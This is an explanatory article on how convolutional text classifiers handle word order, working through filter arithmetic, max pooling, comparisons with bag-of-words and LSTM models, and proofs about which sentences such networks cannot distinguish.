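# Word order in convolutional text classifiers: what filters and max pooling preserve, and what word-shuffling tests show

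## How convolutional and recurrent text classifiers read a sentence

Text classification assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, a topic for a news story, or spam or not spam for an email. A text CNN (convolutional neural network) does this by sliding small pattern detectors, called filters, along the text, keeping the best match for each filter, and computing the label from those matches. Researchers developed CNNs for images and speech before applying them to sentences, and for some years after 2014 the text CNN was one of the standard neural methods for text classification.

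"The film was good, not bad" and "the film was bad, not good" contain the same six words but express opposite opinions, so a classifier needs word order to tell them apart. How much of that difference a text CNN preserves depends on a few arithmetic steps, all of which can be shown with the short review *the acting was not very good*.

### From words to a label

The review has $n = 6$ words. The network first looks up the vector $x_i$ of each word $i$ in a table that holds one vector of $d$ numbers, called a word embedding, for every word in its vocabulary. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) used $d = 300$, with vectors that a different network had learned from 100 billion words of Google News. This example uses $d = 2$ and assumes that the first number measures praise and the second negation, though real dimensions seldom have such clear meanings. The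 vectors are $(1, 0)$ for *good*, $(0, 1)$ for *not*, $(0.3, 0)$ for *very*, $(0.2, 0)$ for *acting*, and $(0, 0)$ for both *the* and *was*.

The network then cuts the sentence into overlapping windows of $h$ consecutive words. With window width $h = 3$ there are $n - h + 1 = 4$ of them, from *the acting was* to *not very good*. Joining the vectors in a window end to end gives one vector of $hd$ numbers:

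$$u_i = [x_i; x_{i+1}; \ldots; x_{i+h-1}]$$

A filter $f_j$ is a list of $hd$ learned weights, one for each number in the window. It splits naturally into $h$ slots, one per word position, and slot $r$ has its own weights $f_j^{(r)}$. The score of window $i$ under filter $j$ is the sum of the slot scores plus a constant $b_j$, the bias:

$$F_{ij} = u_i \cdot f_j + b_j = \sum_{r=1}^{h} x_{i+r-1} \cdot f_j^{(r)} + b_j$$

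The bias adds the same amount to every window's score, so it doesn't affect which window max pooling selects. The example sets it to zero. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) mentions in passing that the bias doesn't affect the selection.

Suppose there are $m = 2$ filters. Filter 1 has slot weights $(0, 2)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, so it scores highest on a negation followed two words later by praise. Filter 2 has $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ and responds to praise alone. Their scores are:

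| Window | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the acting was | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| acting was not | 0 | 0.2 |
| was not very | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| not very good | 4.3 | 2.3 |

Texts vary in length and so does this table, but the final classifier needs an input of fixed size. Global max pooling solves that by keeping only the highest score in each column:

$$p_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max_i F_{ij}\right)$$

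ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Kim applies it to every window score before taking the maximum, and Jacovi and colleagues apply it afterwards. The result is the same either way, because ReLU never raises a lower score above a higher one. In the example, the pooled vector is $p = (4.3, 2.3)$, which doesn't record where in the review the highest-scoring windows were.

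Last comes a linear classifier. It has a weight matrix $W$ with one row per label, and a function called softmax that turns the row totals into probabilities:

$$o = \mathrm{softmax}(Wp)$$

This layer usually adds a bias too, which this example omits. The positive label has the row $(-1, 1.5)$ and the negative label has $(1, -1.5)$. The totals are $-0.85$ and $0.85$, which softmax turns into a probability of about 0.85 for "negative". Without the word *not*, the pooled vector becomes $(2.3, 2.3)$, and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of about 0.91.

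Training starts from random filters and gradually adjusts $f_j$, $b_j$, $W$ and often the embeddings to make the correct label of each training text more probable. Model sizes vary. Kim used 100 filters of each of the widths 3, 4 and 5, which makes $m = 300$ pooled scores and 360,000 filter weights. Jacovi and colleagues used 50-dimensional embeddings and widths of 2, 3 and 4. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, put an extra layer of 150 units between the pooled vector and the output, which lets the classifier combine the scores in more complicated ways, though it still has only the $m$ scores to combine.

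### The bag of words and the LSTM

A natural baseline for measuring the effect of word order is a model that ignores it. A bag of words records which words occur in a text, and perhaps how often, but not where. The classic version feeds a long list of word counts into a linear classifier, often after applying TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words found in most texts. The neural version adds up the word embeddings. For the example review, the sum is $(1.5, 1)$ for all 720 orderings of its six words. A bag of n-grams does the same with short runs of words. If it counts bigrams, *not bad* and *not good* become separate entries, so it captures a little local order.

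At the other end stands the LSTM, short for long short-term memory, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It is a recurrent network: it processes one word at a time with the same weights and hands its result on to the next step. At word $t$ it has the embedding $x_t$, a memory $c_{t-1}$ and an output state $s_{t-1}$, the last two from the previous step. From $x_t$ and $s_{t-1}$ it computes a candidate update $\tilde{c}_t$ and three gates $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. Then, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry,

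$$c_t = \alpha_t \odot c_{t-1} + \beta_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad s_t = \gamma_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

$\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, $\beta_t$ how much of the new word enters the memory, and $\gamma_t$ how much of the memory goes into the output. In the simplest design, the classifier uses $s_n$, the state after the last word.

When the LSTM reaches *good* in the example, its state already contains some information about *not*, and that state helps to set the gates and the candidate update for *good*. The same word can therefore change the memory differently depending on everything that came before it. Swapping two words anywhere may change every state from that point on, with no window to limit the effect. But if training pushes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ close to 1 and makes the candidate depend on $x_t$ alone, the memory is very nearly a sum with one term per word, and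 the LSTM acts as a bag of words. The dependence on earlier words can also be uneven. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) point out in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* that recurrent networks are biased towards the latest words and are worse at retaining n-grams from further back.

### The datasets

Nine datasets appear often in work on word order. The figures for MR, SST-2 and TREC come from Kim and from Kalchbrenner and colleagues, and those for Elec and Yelp Polarity come from Jacovi and colleagues. The IMDB split comes from *MASE* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers' predictions.

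| Dataset | Texts and labels | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MR (Rotten Tomatoes) | One-sentence film reviews, positive or negative | 10,662 sentences of about 20 words |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, without the neutral ones | 6,920 for training, 872 for development, 1,821 for testing |
| TREC | Questions, sorted into six types by the answer they call for (a person, a place, a number and so on) | 5,452 for training, 500 for testing, about 10 words each |
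| IMDB | Full-length film reviews, positive or negative | 50,000, half of them for testing |
| Elec | Amazon reviews of electronic products, positive or negative | 200,000 for training, 25,000 for testing |
| Yelp Polarity | Reviews of businesses, positive or negative | 560,000 for training, 38,000 for testing |
| Yahoo Answers | Questions with their answers, in ten topics | 1.4 million for training, 60,000 for testing |
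| RCV1 | Reuters news stories, labelled by topic | About 800,000 |
| SNLI | Pairs of sentences: the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither | About 570,000 pairs |

SST-2's annotators labelled phrases within sentences as well as whole sentences, and both Kim and Kalchbrenner and colleagues trained on those phrases as separate examples. This matters for word order because a network can then be trained on a phrase like *not very good* with its own label, which teaches negation far more directly than a label for a whole review does.

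### Where the design came from

Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, combined word embeddings, convolution and a maximum over the sentence in one network, but used it to tag words rather than classify texts. For most of their tagging tasks, a fixed window around the word was enough. Semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom, was the exception, because the verb that determines a word's role may be far outside the window. For that task they ran the filters over the whole sentence and took each filter's maximum over "time", a term from speech recognition, where Alex Waibel and colleagues had introduced such networks in 1989. They chose the maximum over the average because, they argued, most words in a sentence have no influence on the role of any given word.

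Their network also received each word's distance from the verb and from the word under consideration, inputs that later text classifiers dropped. Because the input included position, losing it in pooling did less harm. A review classifier has no special verb to measure from, and Kim's network has no position features.

Kalchbrenner and colleagues brought the plain design to sentence classification in April 2014, mainly as a baseline for their own network, which was deeper and kept several top scores per filter in their original order. The plain network with max pooling scored lowest, which looks odd today. On the two-way film review task it reached 77.1%, against 80.5% for a neural bag of words and 86.8% for their own network. On TREC the scores were 84.4%, 88.2% and 93.0%. They blamed max pooling for throwing away most of the sentiment in the sentence.

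In August, Kim published results for what Kim considered essentially the same plain network. On the same film review test, it scored 82.7% with randomly initialised embeddings and 87.2% with pretrained embeddings that were adjusted during training. A variant with two sets of embeddings scored 88.1%. Kim attributed the improvement over the earlier version to greater capacity, with more filters and several filter widths. That seems right, since the earlier version had one filter width and produced 48 pooled scores, one per embedding dimension, while Kim's produced 300. Within four months, the plain text CNN went from losing to an order-free baseline to beating that baseline's score, without any change in how it handled word order.

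Kim's version became the standard one. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, thought it simple and strong enough to replace the usual linear baselines. They also noted that it closely resembled a model by Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang, which applied filters to raw word identities instead of embeddings and was intended for longer documents.

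### Text CNNs in 2026

Few people would now choose a text CNN for accuracy. The alternatives are mostly transformers, networks in which each word's vector can draw on every other word at each layer, and they come pretrained on huge amounts of text. They range from models small enough to fine-tune on one graphics card to large language models.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, August 2026) directly compares a range of small classifiers trained to sort harmful prompts into seven categories. The training labels came from Llama Guard 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters built for this purpose. The paper reports macro-F1, which balances misses against false alarms in each category and then averages over the categories, on 1,176 prompts whose labels did not come from Llama Guard 3. It also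 reports how fast the small models ran on an ordinary processor.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Milliseconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.556 | not timed |
| Linear classifier on TF-IDF n-grams | 0.529 | 1.10 |
| DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer | 0.500 | 24.49 |
| Text CNN | 0.451 | 0.39 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.439 | 1.34 |

The text CNN scored lower than a bag of n-grams, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. The n-grams included words, bigrams and runs of three to five characters. The gap between the text CNN and the LSTM is too small to be meaningful, since another run of the text CNN in the same paper scored 0.422. On a separate set of adversarially worded prompts, the transformer did much better, scoring 0.618 against 0.502. However, the text CNN and the LSTM both started from random embeddings, and Kim's results suggest that pretrained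 ones are worth several points. *Function-based Labels for Complementary Recommendation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in classifying pairs of products, with a macro-F1 of about 0.71 for a text CNN, about 0.82 for linear models and 0.911 for the pretrained transformer ModernBERT.

*A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared twelve methods, none of them a CNN, on 22 datasets. On the SST-2 sentences, a linear support vector machine scored 78.9, the fine-tuned transformer RoBERTa 93.2 and the fine-tuned language model LLaMA 3.1 96.5. Kim's 2014 CNN result of 88.1% would fall between the linear model and RoBERTa, but the comparison is rough because the measures and test splits differ. The text CNN's remaining advantages are its speed and a structure simple enough to work through by hand.

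### Three questions about word order

People often cite the same experiment as evidence that CNNs ignore word order and that word order doesn't matter for sentiment. These are different claims, and they involve three separate questions, which are whether a network can represent word order, whether a trained network uses it, and whether using it helps with the task.

An architecture can represent word order if some setting of its weights gives different outputs for two orderings of the same words. A bag-of-words model cannot do this, whatever its weights. A text CNN can, at least for words that fit in one window. For example, filter 1 above gives *not very good* a score of 4.3 and *good very not* a score of 0.3. An LSTM can do it for the whole text.

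Whether a trained network uses word order depends on the weights it learned, so the formulas that define the network can't settle the question. An LSTM, for example, can use word order but may learn to do little more than add up its words. To find out, researchers have to change the order of the words in the trained network's input and see whether its predictions change.

How much word order helps a classifier depends on the data. If words like *awful* and *superb* are enough to label nearly every review, a classifier that ignores word order will do nearly as well as one that uses it. The obvious test is to train both kinds on the same examples and compare their accuracy, but other differences between the models can distort the comparison. In results from April 2014, a bag-of-words model scored 80.5% on film reviews and a plain text CNN scored 77.1%. That gap had more to do with the number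 of filters than with whether local word order is useful for film reviews.

Whether a network can represent word order, whether it uses order, and whether order helps on the task are largely separate questions. A network that cannot represent order cannot use it, but that is about the only safe inference. A network may use order on a task where order doesn't help. Its filters were trained on text in normal word order, so it can misclassify scrambled text even if a bag-of-words model would have scored just as well. Order may also help on a task when the network cannot preserve it, and then no amount of training data will make up the loss.

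## How a convolution filter handles word order inside its window

A text CNN's classifier gets word-order information only through its filters, and each filter processes one window at a time. A filter computes a window's score using only multiplication and addition, so we can work out exactly when word order changes the score.

### A score table for each filter

A window's score, as above, is the sum of its slot scores plus the bias. Write $s_r(w) = x_w \cdot f^{(r)}$ for the slot score of word $w$ in slot $r$, where $x_w$ is the word's embedding. The window $w_1 w_2 \ldots w_h$ then scores

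$$F(w_1 \ldots w_h) = s_1(w_1) + s_2(w_2) + \cdots + s_h(w_h) + b$$

*Molding CNNs for text* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2015) describes a convolution filter as a set of smaller filters, one for each word in the window.

Once training has fixed the embeddings and weights, a table with a row for each word and a column for each slot could replace the filter entirely. For the filter that gave *not very good* a score of 4.3 in the example review, three of the rows are:

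| Word | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *not* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *very* | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| *good* | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The values for *not very good* are 2, 0.3 and 2, while those for *good very not* are 0, 0.3 and 0, because changing the word order changes which cells the values come from.

### When swapping two words changes the score

Take a filter of width 2 and two words $a$ and $b$, and write $\beta$ for the bias to keep it apart from the word. In one order the score is $s_1(a) + s_2(b) + \beta$, and in the other it is $s_1(b) + s_2(a) + \beta$. Subtracting and regrouping by word gives

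$$F(a\,b) - F(b\,a) = \big(s_1(a) - s_2(a)\big) - \big(s_1(b) - s_2(b)\big)$$

A word's slot preference is how much more it scores in slot 1 than in slot 2. The filter is sensitive to the order of two words exactly when their slot preferences differ. If *a* and *b* both score 0.7 more in slot 1 than in slot 2, swapping them leaves the filter's score unchanged, even though the slots have different weights. The score for *a b* minus the score for *b a* is $(x_a - x_b) \cdot (f^{(1)} - f^{(2)})$, which is zero if the two slots have identical weights, if the two words have identical embeddings, or if the two difference vectors are at right angles.

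Suppose a filter with bias $-2.5$ has these slot scores:

| Word | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *not* | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| *good* | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

*Not good* scores $2 + 1.5 - 2.5 = 1.0$, and the rectifier (ReLU) leaves it at 1.0. *Good not* scores $0.5 + 0.3 - 2.5 = -1.7$, which the rectifier turns into 0. The raw scores differ by 2.7, which matches the formula's result, $1.7 - (-1.0)$.

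The bias cancels out of the formula, but it still affects the filter's output. With a bias of 0, the outputs would be 3.5 and 0.8. With a bias of $-4$, both would be 0, so the order of the two words would have no effect on the rest of the network, even though the raw scores would still differ by 2.7.

### The limit of a single filter

A filter adds the scores from its slots, so a word in a given slot contributes the same amount whatever its neighbours are. *Bad* in slot 2 adds the same score after *not* as after *very*, though *not bad* and *very bad* have nearly opposite meanings.

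This rules out some quite ordinary patterns. Suppose a filter should detect unfavourable phrases, so it should pass *not good* and *very bad* (score above zero) and reject *not bad* and *very good* (score of zero or less). Passing the unfavourable pair requires

$$s_1(\textit{not}) + s_2(\textit{good}) + \beta > 0, \qquad s_1(\textit{very}) + s_2(\textit{bad}) + \beta > 0$$

and rejecting the favourable pair requires

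$$s_1(\textit{not}) + s_2(\textit{bad}) + \beta \le 0, \qquad s_1(\textit{very}) + s_2(\textit{good}) + \beta \le 0$$

Adding the two conditions in the upper line shows that the sum of all four slot scores plus $2\beta$ is greater than zero. Adding the two in the lower line shows that the same quantity is zero or less. So no weights, embeddings or bias can satisfy all four conditions. This is the exclusive-or problem, the textbook example of a rule that a single linear unit cannot compute.

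Swapping two words in a filter's window changes the raw score by an amount that depends only on those two words and their slots, because the other words add the same amount before and after the swap. Changing *not really good* to *really not good* makes a verdict more negative, while changing *not really bad* to *really not bad* makes it more positive. But a single filter of width 3 must change its raw score by the same amount in both cases.

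A filter of width 2 also uses the same ranking of words by slot preference for every pair. It can't score *boat house*, *house party* and *party boat* all above their reversals, because *boat* would need a higher slot preference than *house*, *house* than *party*, and *party* than *boat*.

### Two filters solve it

Give both filters a bias of $-2.5$. Filter A has slot scores $s_1(\textit{not}) = 2$ and $s_2(\textit{good}) = 1.5$, filter B has $s_1(\textit{very}) = 2$ and $s_2(\textit{bad}) = 1.5$, and the other scores for these words are zero. After the rectifier, the outputs are:

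| Phrase | Filter A | Filter B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *not good* | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| *very bad* | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *not bad* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *very good* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final classifier only has to give both filters a positive weight for the "negative" label. The rectifier is essential because without it, the sum of the two filters' outputs would be another sum of slot scores, and the proof above would apply to it.

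Johnson and Zhang (2015), in *Semi-supervised Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization via Region Embedding*, proved more generally that one filter can detect any "simple concept", which specifies a group of words for each slot and whether the word in that slot must or must not belong to the group. For example, slot 1 might require *am* or *is*, slot 2 might forbid *not* and *never*, and slot 3 might require *happy* or *satisfied*. In each slot, the filter's weight is 1 for required words, $-1$ for forbidden words and 0 for all others. Its bias is 1 minus the number of slots that require something, here $-1$. *Am very satisfied* then scores 1, while *am not satisfied* scores 0.

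A union of $q$ simple concepts needs at most $q$ filters. *Not good* or *very bad* is a union of two, so it needs exactly two filters, since the argument above shows that one is not enough. With enough filters, a weighted sum of their outputs can reproduce any function of the window, including any dependence on word order. But the proof uses one filter for every possible window, which would take 27 trillion filters for a vocabulary of 30,000 words and windows of three. It shows what the architecture can represent but offers little guidance about a network with a few hundred filters.

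These proofs also assume that every cell of the score table is a free weight, which holds when the network's input is raw word identities. With embeddings, a word's scores in all $h$ slots come from the same $d$ numbers. *Modeling Order in Neural Word Embeddings at Scale* (2015) identifies this as a problem in training word vectors, where one embedding per word has to suit the detectors at every window position. In a text CNN, words with similar embeddings get similar scores in every slot. *Good* and *bad* often have nearly the same embedding because they occur in similar contexts, so to score them differently, a filter needs large weights on the few dimensions that separate them.

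Another way around the limit is to multiply the slot scores instead of adding them, as Lei and colleagues do. They argue that n-grams are useful because their words interact, and that ordinary convolution misses this interaction at first. If *not* scores 1 and *very* scores $-1$ in slot 1, and *good* scores 1 and *bad* scores $-1$ in slot 2, the products are 1 for *not good* and *very bad* and $-1$ for *not bad* and *very good*, so one filter can separate the two pairs. On the film review sentences behind SST-2, sorted into five grades of sentiment, their network reached 50.6% accuracy, against 47.2% for the same network with ordinary filters. With only two grades, the accuracies were 87.0% and 86.2%. Part of this gain comes from letting the filters match phrases with gaps in them, since accuracy fell when Lei and colleagues turned that feature off.

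Addition has the advantage of letting a filter generalise. The entries in a bag of bigrams share nothing, as *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) points out, so a model trained on *very good* but not *quite good* learns nothing about the second phrase from the first. A filter that has learned a high score for *good* in slot 2 applies it after any word, including words that never came before *good* in training.

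### Width 1 and bow-convolution

A filter of width 1 has weights for only one position, so a particular word gets the same score wherever it occurs, and the highest score in the text is the same for every word order. A text CNN that uses only width-1 filters with global max pooling is therefore a kind of bag-of-words model.

Width-1 filters can still be useful. Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, trained them on SST-2 and plotted the words before and after convolution. The layer had adapted the words' meanings to film reviews. *Killer*, for example, moved from near words like *awful* towards the positive words, since reviewers often use it as praise. In the network Madasu and Rao then proposed, an LSTM reads the width-1 outputs in sentence order, so it can use word order even though no single output contains any.

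Filters with several slots can also lose order, if the slots share their weights. Johnson and Zhang's *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) compares the two designs directly. Its networks take one-hot vectors as input, which are lists of zeros as long as the vocabulary with a single 1 at the word's own place. The paper's toy vocabulary is *don't*, *hate*, *I*, *it*, *love*, so *I* becomes 00100, and the text is *I love it*. In seq-convolution, the network joins the vectors of a window end to end, which gives each slot its own weights. In bow-convolution, it merges them into one vector that records only which words are present. With windows of two words, and with the reversed window *love I* added for comparison, the vectors are:

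| Window | Seq-convolution | Bow-convolution |
|---|---|---|
| *I love* | 00100 00001 | 00101 |
| *love it* | 00001 00010 | 00011 |
| *love I* | 00001 00100 | 00101 |

*I love* and *love I* have different seq-vectors but the same bow-vector. As long as no word occurs twice in a window, bow-convolution gives the same scores as a seq-convolution that gives each word the same weight in every slot. With those weights, all slot preferences are zero, so the order formula always gives zero.

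Bow-convolution still keeps some information about order, because its output depends on which words share a window. The primer contrasts *it was not good, it was actually quite bad* with *it was not bad, it was actually quite good*, which are identical as bags of words. Bow-convolution can distinguish them with two-word windows, since *not* and *good* are neighbours only in the first, but not with a window wide enough to cover the whole sentence.

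A bow-filter does worse on the pair *the film was good, not bad* and *the film was bad, not good*. Without the comma, the two-word windows in both sentences contain the same unordered pairs, except that one sentence has *was* with *good* and the other has *was* with *bad*. A bow-filter for *not* with *good* responds equally to both sentences because it gives *good not* in the first the same score as *not good* in the second. The seq-filter from the worked example gives *good not* 0 and *not good* 1.0.

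In exchange, bow-convolution uses fewer weights. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a seq-filter has 90,000 weights at width 3 and 600,000 at width 20, while a bow-filter has 30,000 at any width. After tuning both kinds on held-out data, Johnson and Zhang chose seq-convolution over 3 words for sentiment and bow-convolution over 20 words for news topics.

### Does a weighted sum lose the sequence?

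A convolution filter's score is a sum over word positions, so Madasu and Rao correctly describe convolution as a "weighted sum across timesteps." But this description doesn't support their suggestion that convolution may lose sequential information.

A plain sum does lose order, as the neural bag of words shows. But a sum with different weights at different positions behaves differently. If the first word's vector gets weight $\alpha$ and the second word's gets $\gamma$, then swapping $a$ and $b$ changes the result by

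$$(\alpha x_a + \gamma x_b) - (\alpha x_b + \gamma x_a) = (\alpha - \gamma)(x_a - x_b)$$

This is zero only if the weights are equal or the words have the same vector. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) recommends a weighted sum as an easy way to capture the word order that plain addition ignores, though Madasu and Rao suspect that this operation loses order.

A filter has $d$ weights per position where this scheme has one. With a single weight per position, a word's score in one position is a fixed multiple of its score in the other. In the worked example, *not* scores high in slot 1 and *good* in slot 2, which no pair of position weights could produce. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) uses a method closer to a filter, giving every word two vectors, one for when it comes first in a two-word phrase and one for when it comes second. The sum of the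 two words' vectors then depends on their order, although it is still only a sum.

Madasu and Rao's argument has some merit when applied to a single filter, because the filter outputs one number per window and many windows can produce the same number. Slot scores of 1.5 and 2 add up to 3.5, as do scores of 2 and 1.5, so one filter's output doesn't show which slot contributed more. Several filters with different slot weights can distinguish such cases.

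Their evidence comes from shuffling words at different window widths, which tests how much a trained network's accuracy depends on order. A later section examines the results. Regardless of those results, the formula for a filter shows that convolution can represent order.

### Why wide filters are hard to train

In principle, a wider window makes more word order available to a filter and, apart from effects at the edges of a text, never reduces what the filter can represent. A filter of width 7, for example, can copy one of width 2 by setting the weights at five positions to zero. The difficulty with wider windows is learning the weights.

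To see where the extra weights go, split each slot's weights into the average over all slots and a deviation from it, $f^{(r)} = \bar{f} + g^{(r)}$. The score becomes

$$F = \bar{f} \cdot \sum_{r=1}^{h} x_{w_r} + \sum_{r=1}^{h} g^{(r)} \cdot x_{w_r} + \beta$$

The first term is a bag of words over the window, and only the second depends on word order. The average has $d$ weights. The deviations add up to zero, so they have $(h-1)d$ free weights. With 300-dimensional embeddings, a filter of width 3 has 300 weights for the bag of words and 600 for order. A filter of width 20 also has 300 for the bag of words, but 5,700 for order.

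A wider filter has more weights to learn, but the training data don't grow to match. Every word in a window provides evidence about the filter's average weights across slots, but only the word in slot $r$ provides evidence about how that slot's weights differ from the average. Without padding, a 20-word sentence contains 19 windows of width 2, 14 of width 7 and one of width 20. A filter as wide as the sentence then fits in only one position, so *not good* at the start of one sentence and *not good* at the end of another train different weights. Max pooling reduces the evidence further because each filter learns only from its highest-scoring window in each text. Under these conditions, a filter can more easily learn roughly the same weights for every slot, and a filter with identical weights in every slot treats its window as a bag of words.

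*How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional or Recurrent Neural Network?* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of training examples needed to estimate a filter to a given accuracy grows in proportion to its number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. Widening a filter from 3 words to 20 would then take almost seven times as many examples. The theorem covers a simpler network than a text CNN, one that adds up the raw scores of all windows with no rectifier and no maximum. Word order hardly affects the output of such a network, because nearly every word passes through every slot. The result supports the point about counting weights, but it can't show how many examples a real text CNN needs to learn order.

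*Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) puts the best filter widths for classifying short sentences between 1 and 10 words. Wider windows also seem to become more useful with more data. When Johnson and Zhang added features learned from 75,000 to 200,000 unlabelled reviews to their sentiment classifiers, the best width rose from 3 words to 5. They explain that longer regions are more predictive, but that data on them are sparse when a network learns only from labelled texts. Most of the added features came from unordered windows, however, so the wider window may have helped by taking in more words rather than by making better use of their order.

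Bow-convolution keeps the number of weights from growing with the window size by ignoring word order inside the window. An LSTM applies the same weights at every step, so its number of weights doesn't depend on how far apart two words are. This was part of the reason Johnson and Zhang (2016), in *Supervised and Semi-Supervised Text Categorization using LSTM for Region Embeddings*, replaced the convolution layer with an LSTM and kept the pooling.

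## What max pooling keeps of a sentence and what it discards

A filter scores every window of a text, and global max pooling keeps only the highest score. This step causes most of the loss of word order in a text CNN. How much is lost depends on the text. For some texts, the set of windows determines the order of every word, while others share all their windows with a text that means something quite different.

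### Texts with the same windows

Write $S_h(T)$ for the set of different $h$-word windows in a text $T$. A window that occurs five times counts once, and the set has no order. A window's score depends only on the words in it, so the pooled score of filter $j$ is

$$p_j(T) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max_{w \in S_h(T)} F_j(w)\right)$$

The pooled scores depend only on the set of windows in a text, because reordering or repeating numbers in a list doesn't change the largest one. If two texts have the same set of windows, every filter gives them the same pooled score, so the network returns the same probabilities. This holds for any embeddings, filter weights, number of filters and final classifier.

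If a network has several filter widths, only the widest windows need to be compared to show that two texts produce the same max-pooled output. For example, every two-word window of a text lies inside some three-word window (unless the text has only two words), so two texts with the same three-word windows also have the same two-word windows and the same words. The proof fails if the input includes each word's position, as it did in the 2011 tagging network of Collobert, Weston and colleagues.

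Take these two reviews:

- *the plot was good but the acting was bad*
- *the acting was good but the plot was bad*

Both contain the same eight bigrams: *the plot*, *plot was*, *was good*, *good but*, *but the*, *the acting*, *acting was* and *was bad*. No text CNN of width 2 can tell them apart, however long it trains. At width 3 the reviews share four windows and differ in three each:

| Only in the review that praises the plot | Only in the review that praises the acting |
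|---|---|
| *plot was good* | *acting was good* |
| *but the acting* | *but the plot* |
| *acting was bad* | *plot was bad* |

One filter is now enough to tell the two reviews apart. It adds 1 for *plot* in slot 1, 1 for *good* in slot 3, and 0 for everything else, with a bias of $-1$. *Plot was good* scores 1, while no window of the other review scores above 0.

Both reviews are mixed, so a sentiment classifier might not need to tell them apart. But the pattern also covers *the book was good but the film was bad* and *the film was good but the book was bad*, which give opposite opinions of the film despite having the same bigrams.

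Wider filters can distinguish more sentences, but at any fixed width some sentences with different meanings still contain the same windows. Swapping *plot* and *acting* in *I thought the plot was very good but I thought the acting was very bad* leaves the same set of three-word windows. Telling the two versions apart takes filters of width 4, which can cover *plot was very good*, a phrase that appears only in the original.

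Researchers in string matching met the same problem with letters. Ukkonen (1991), in *Approximate String Matching with q-grams and Maximal Matches*, studied a measure of the distance between two strings based on their q-grams, which are runs of $q$ consecutive characters. Different strings can share all of them. *Katana* and *kanata*, for example, contain the same five pairs of letters. Ukkonen conjectured that two kinds of rearrangement link any two strings with the same q-grams in the same numbers, and Pavel Pevzner later proved it. Kontorovich and Trachtenberg (2012), in *Efficiently decoding strings from their shingles*, set out both. A transposition needs a text in which two sequences of length $q-1$, here called $A$ and $B$, occur in the order $A$, $B$, $A$, $B$. It exchanges the stretch $X$ inside the first pair with the stretch $Y$ inside the second:

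$$\ldots A\,\mathbf{X}\,B \ldots A\,\mathbf{Y}\,B \ldots \quad\longrightarrow\quad \ldots A\,\mathbf{Y}\,B \ldots A\,\mathbf{X}\,B \ldots$$

In the plot and acting pair, $q$ is 2, $A$ is *the*, $B$ is *was*, and *plot* and *acting* change places. The other rearrangement, a rotation, turns $A\,X\,B\,Y\,A$ into $B\,Y\,A\,X\,B$. For example, it turns *boys chase girls chase boys* into *girls chase boys chase girls*. It applies only to a text that begins and ends with the same sequence, which is rare in prose. Many text CNNs add blank padding at both ends, and the windows that include padding mark which word comes first, so they rule out rotations.

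Transpositions are easier to find in English, because a sentence with two parallel clauses is likely to repeat words like *the* and *was* around its content words.

Two texts with different windows can also get the same output, even from an unlimited number of filters. In the embeddings of the worked example, *the* is $(0, 0)$, *very* is $(0.3, 0)$ and *good* is $(1, 0)$. *Very* lies on the line between the other two, so every width-1 filter gives it a score between theirs, and adding *very* to a text that already contains *the* and *good* never changes a maximum. More generally, if a window's vector is a weighted average of the other windows' vectors, no filter can score that window higher than all the others. This never happens with one-hot input, and it is unlikely with embeddings as long as the text has no more distinct words than the embeddings have dimensions.

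### Counts, positions and losing windows

Ukkonen's rearrangements preserve how often each window occurs. Max pooling discards these counts, so many more texts produce the same output. For example, *a very very good film* and *a very very very good film* contain the same set of bigrams, so max pooling over filters of width two gives the same result for both.

*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) uses this to prove that a one-layer CNN with max pooling cannot recognise the strings that contain exactly one *b* among any number of *a*'s. If a long string has two *b*'s so far apart that no window contains both, changing one of them to an *a* leaves the set of distinct windows unchanged. The network must therefore give both strings the same answer, although only the new one has exactly one *b*. Similarly, no such classifier can pick out the reviews that mention the price exactly once.

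The same paper proves that, for any list of forbidden windows, this kind of network can accept exactly the texts that contain none of them. The construction uses one filter for each forbidden window and gives every filter the same negative weight in the final layer.

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) reports that a simple CNN with filter widths of 3, 5, 7 and 11 mostly scored at chance on formal-language tasks, including tasks that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve. But the test strings were longer than any in training, so the change in length, as well as the limits of the architecture, may have contributed to the failures.

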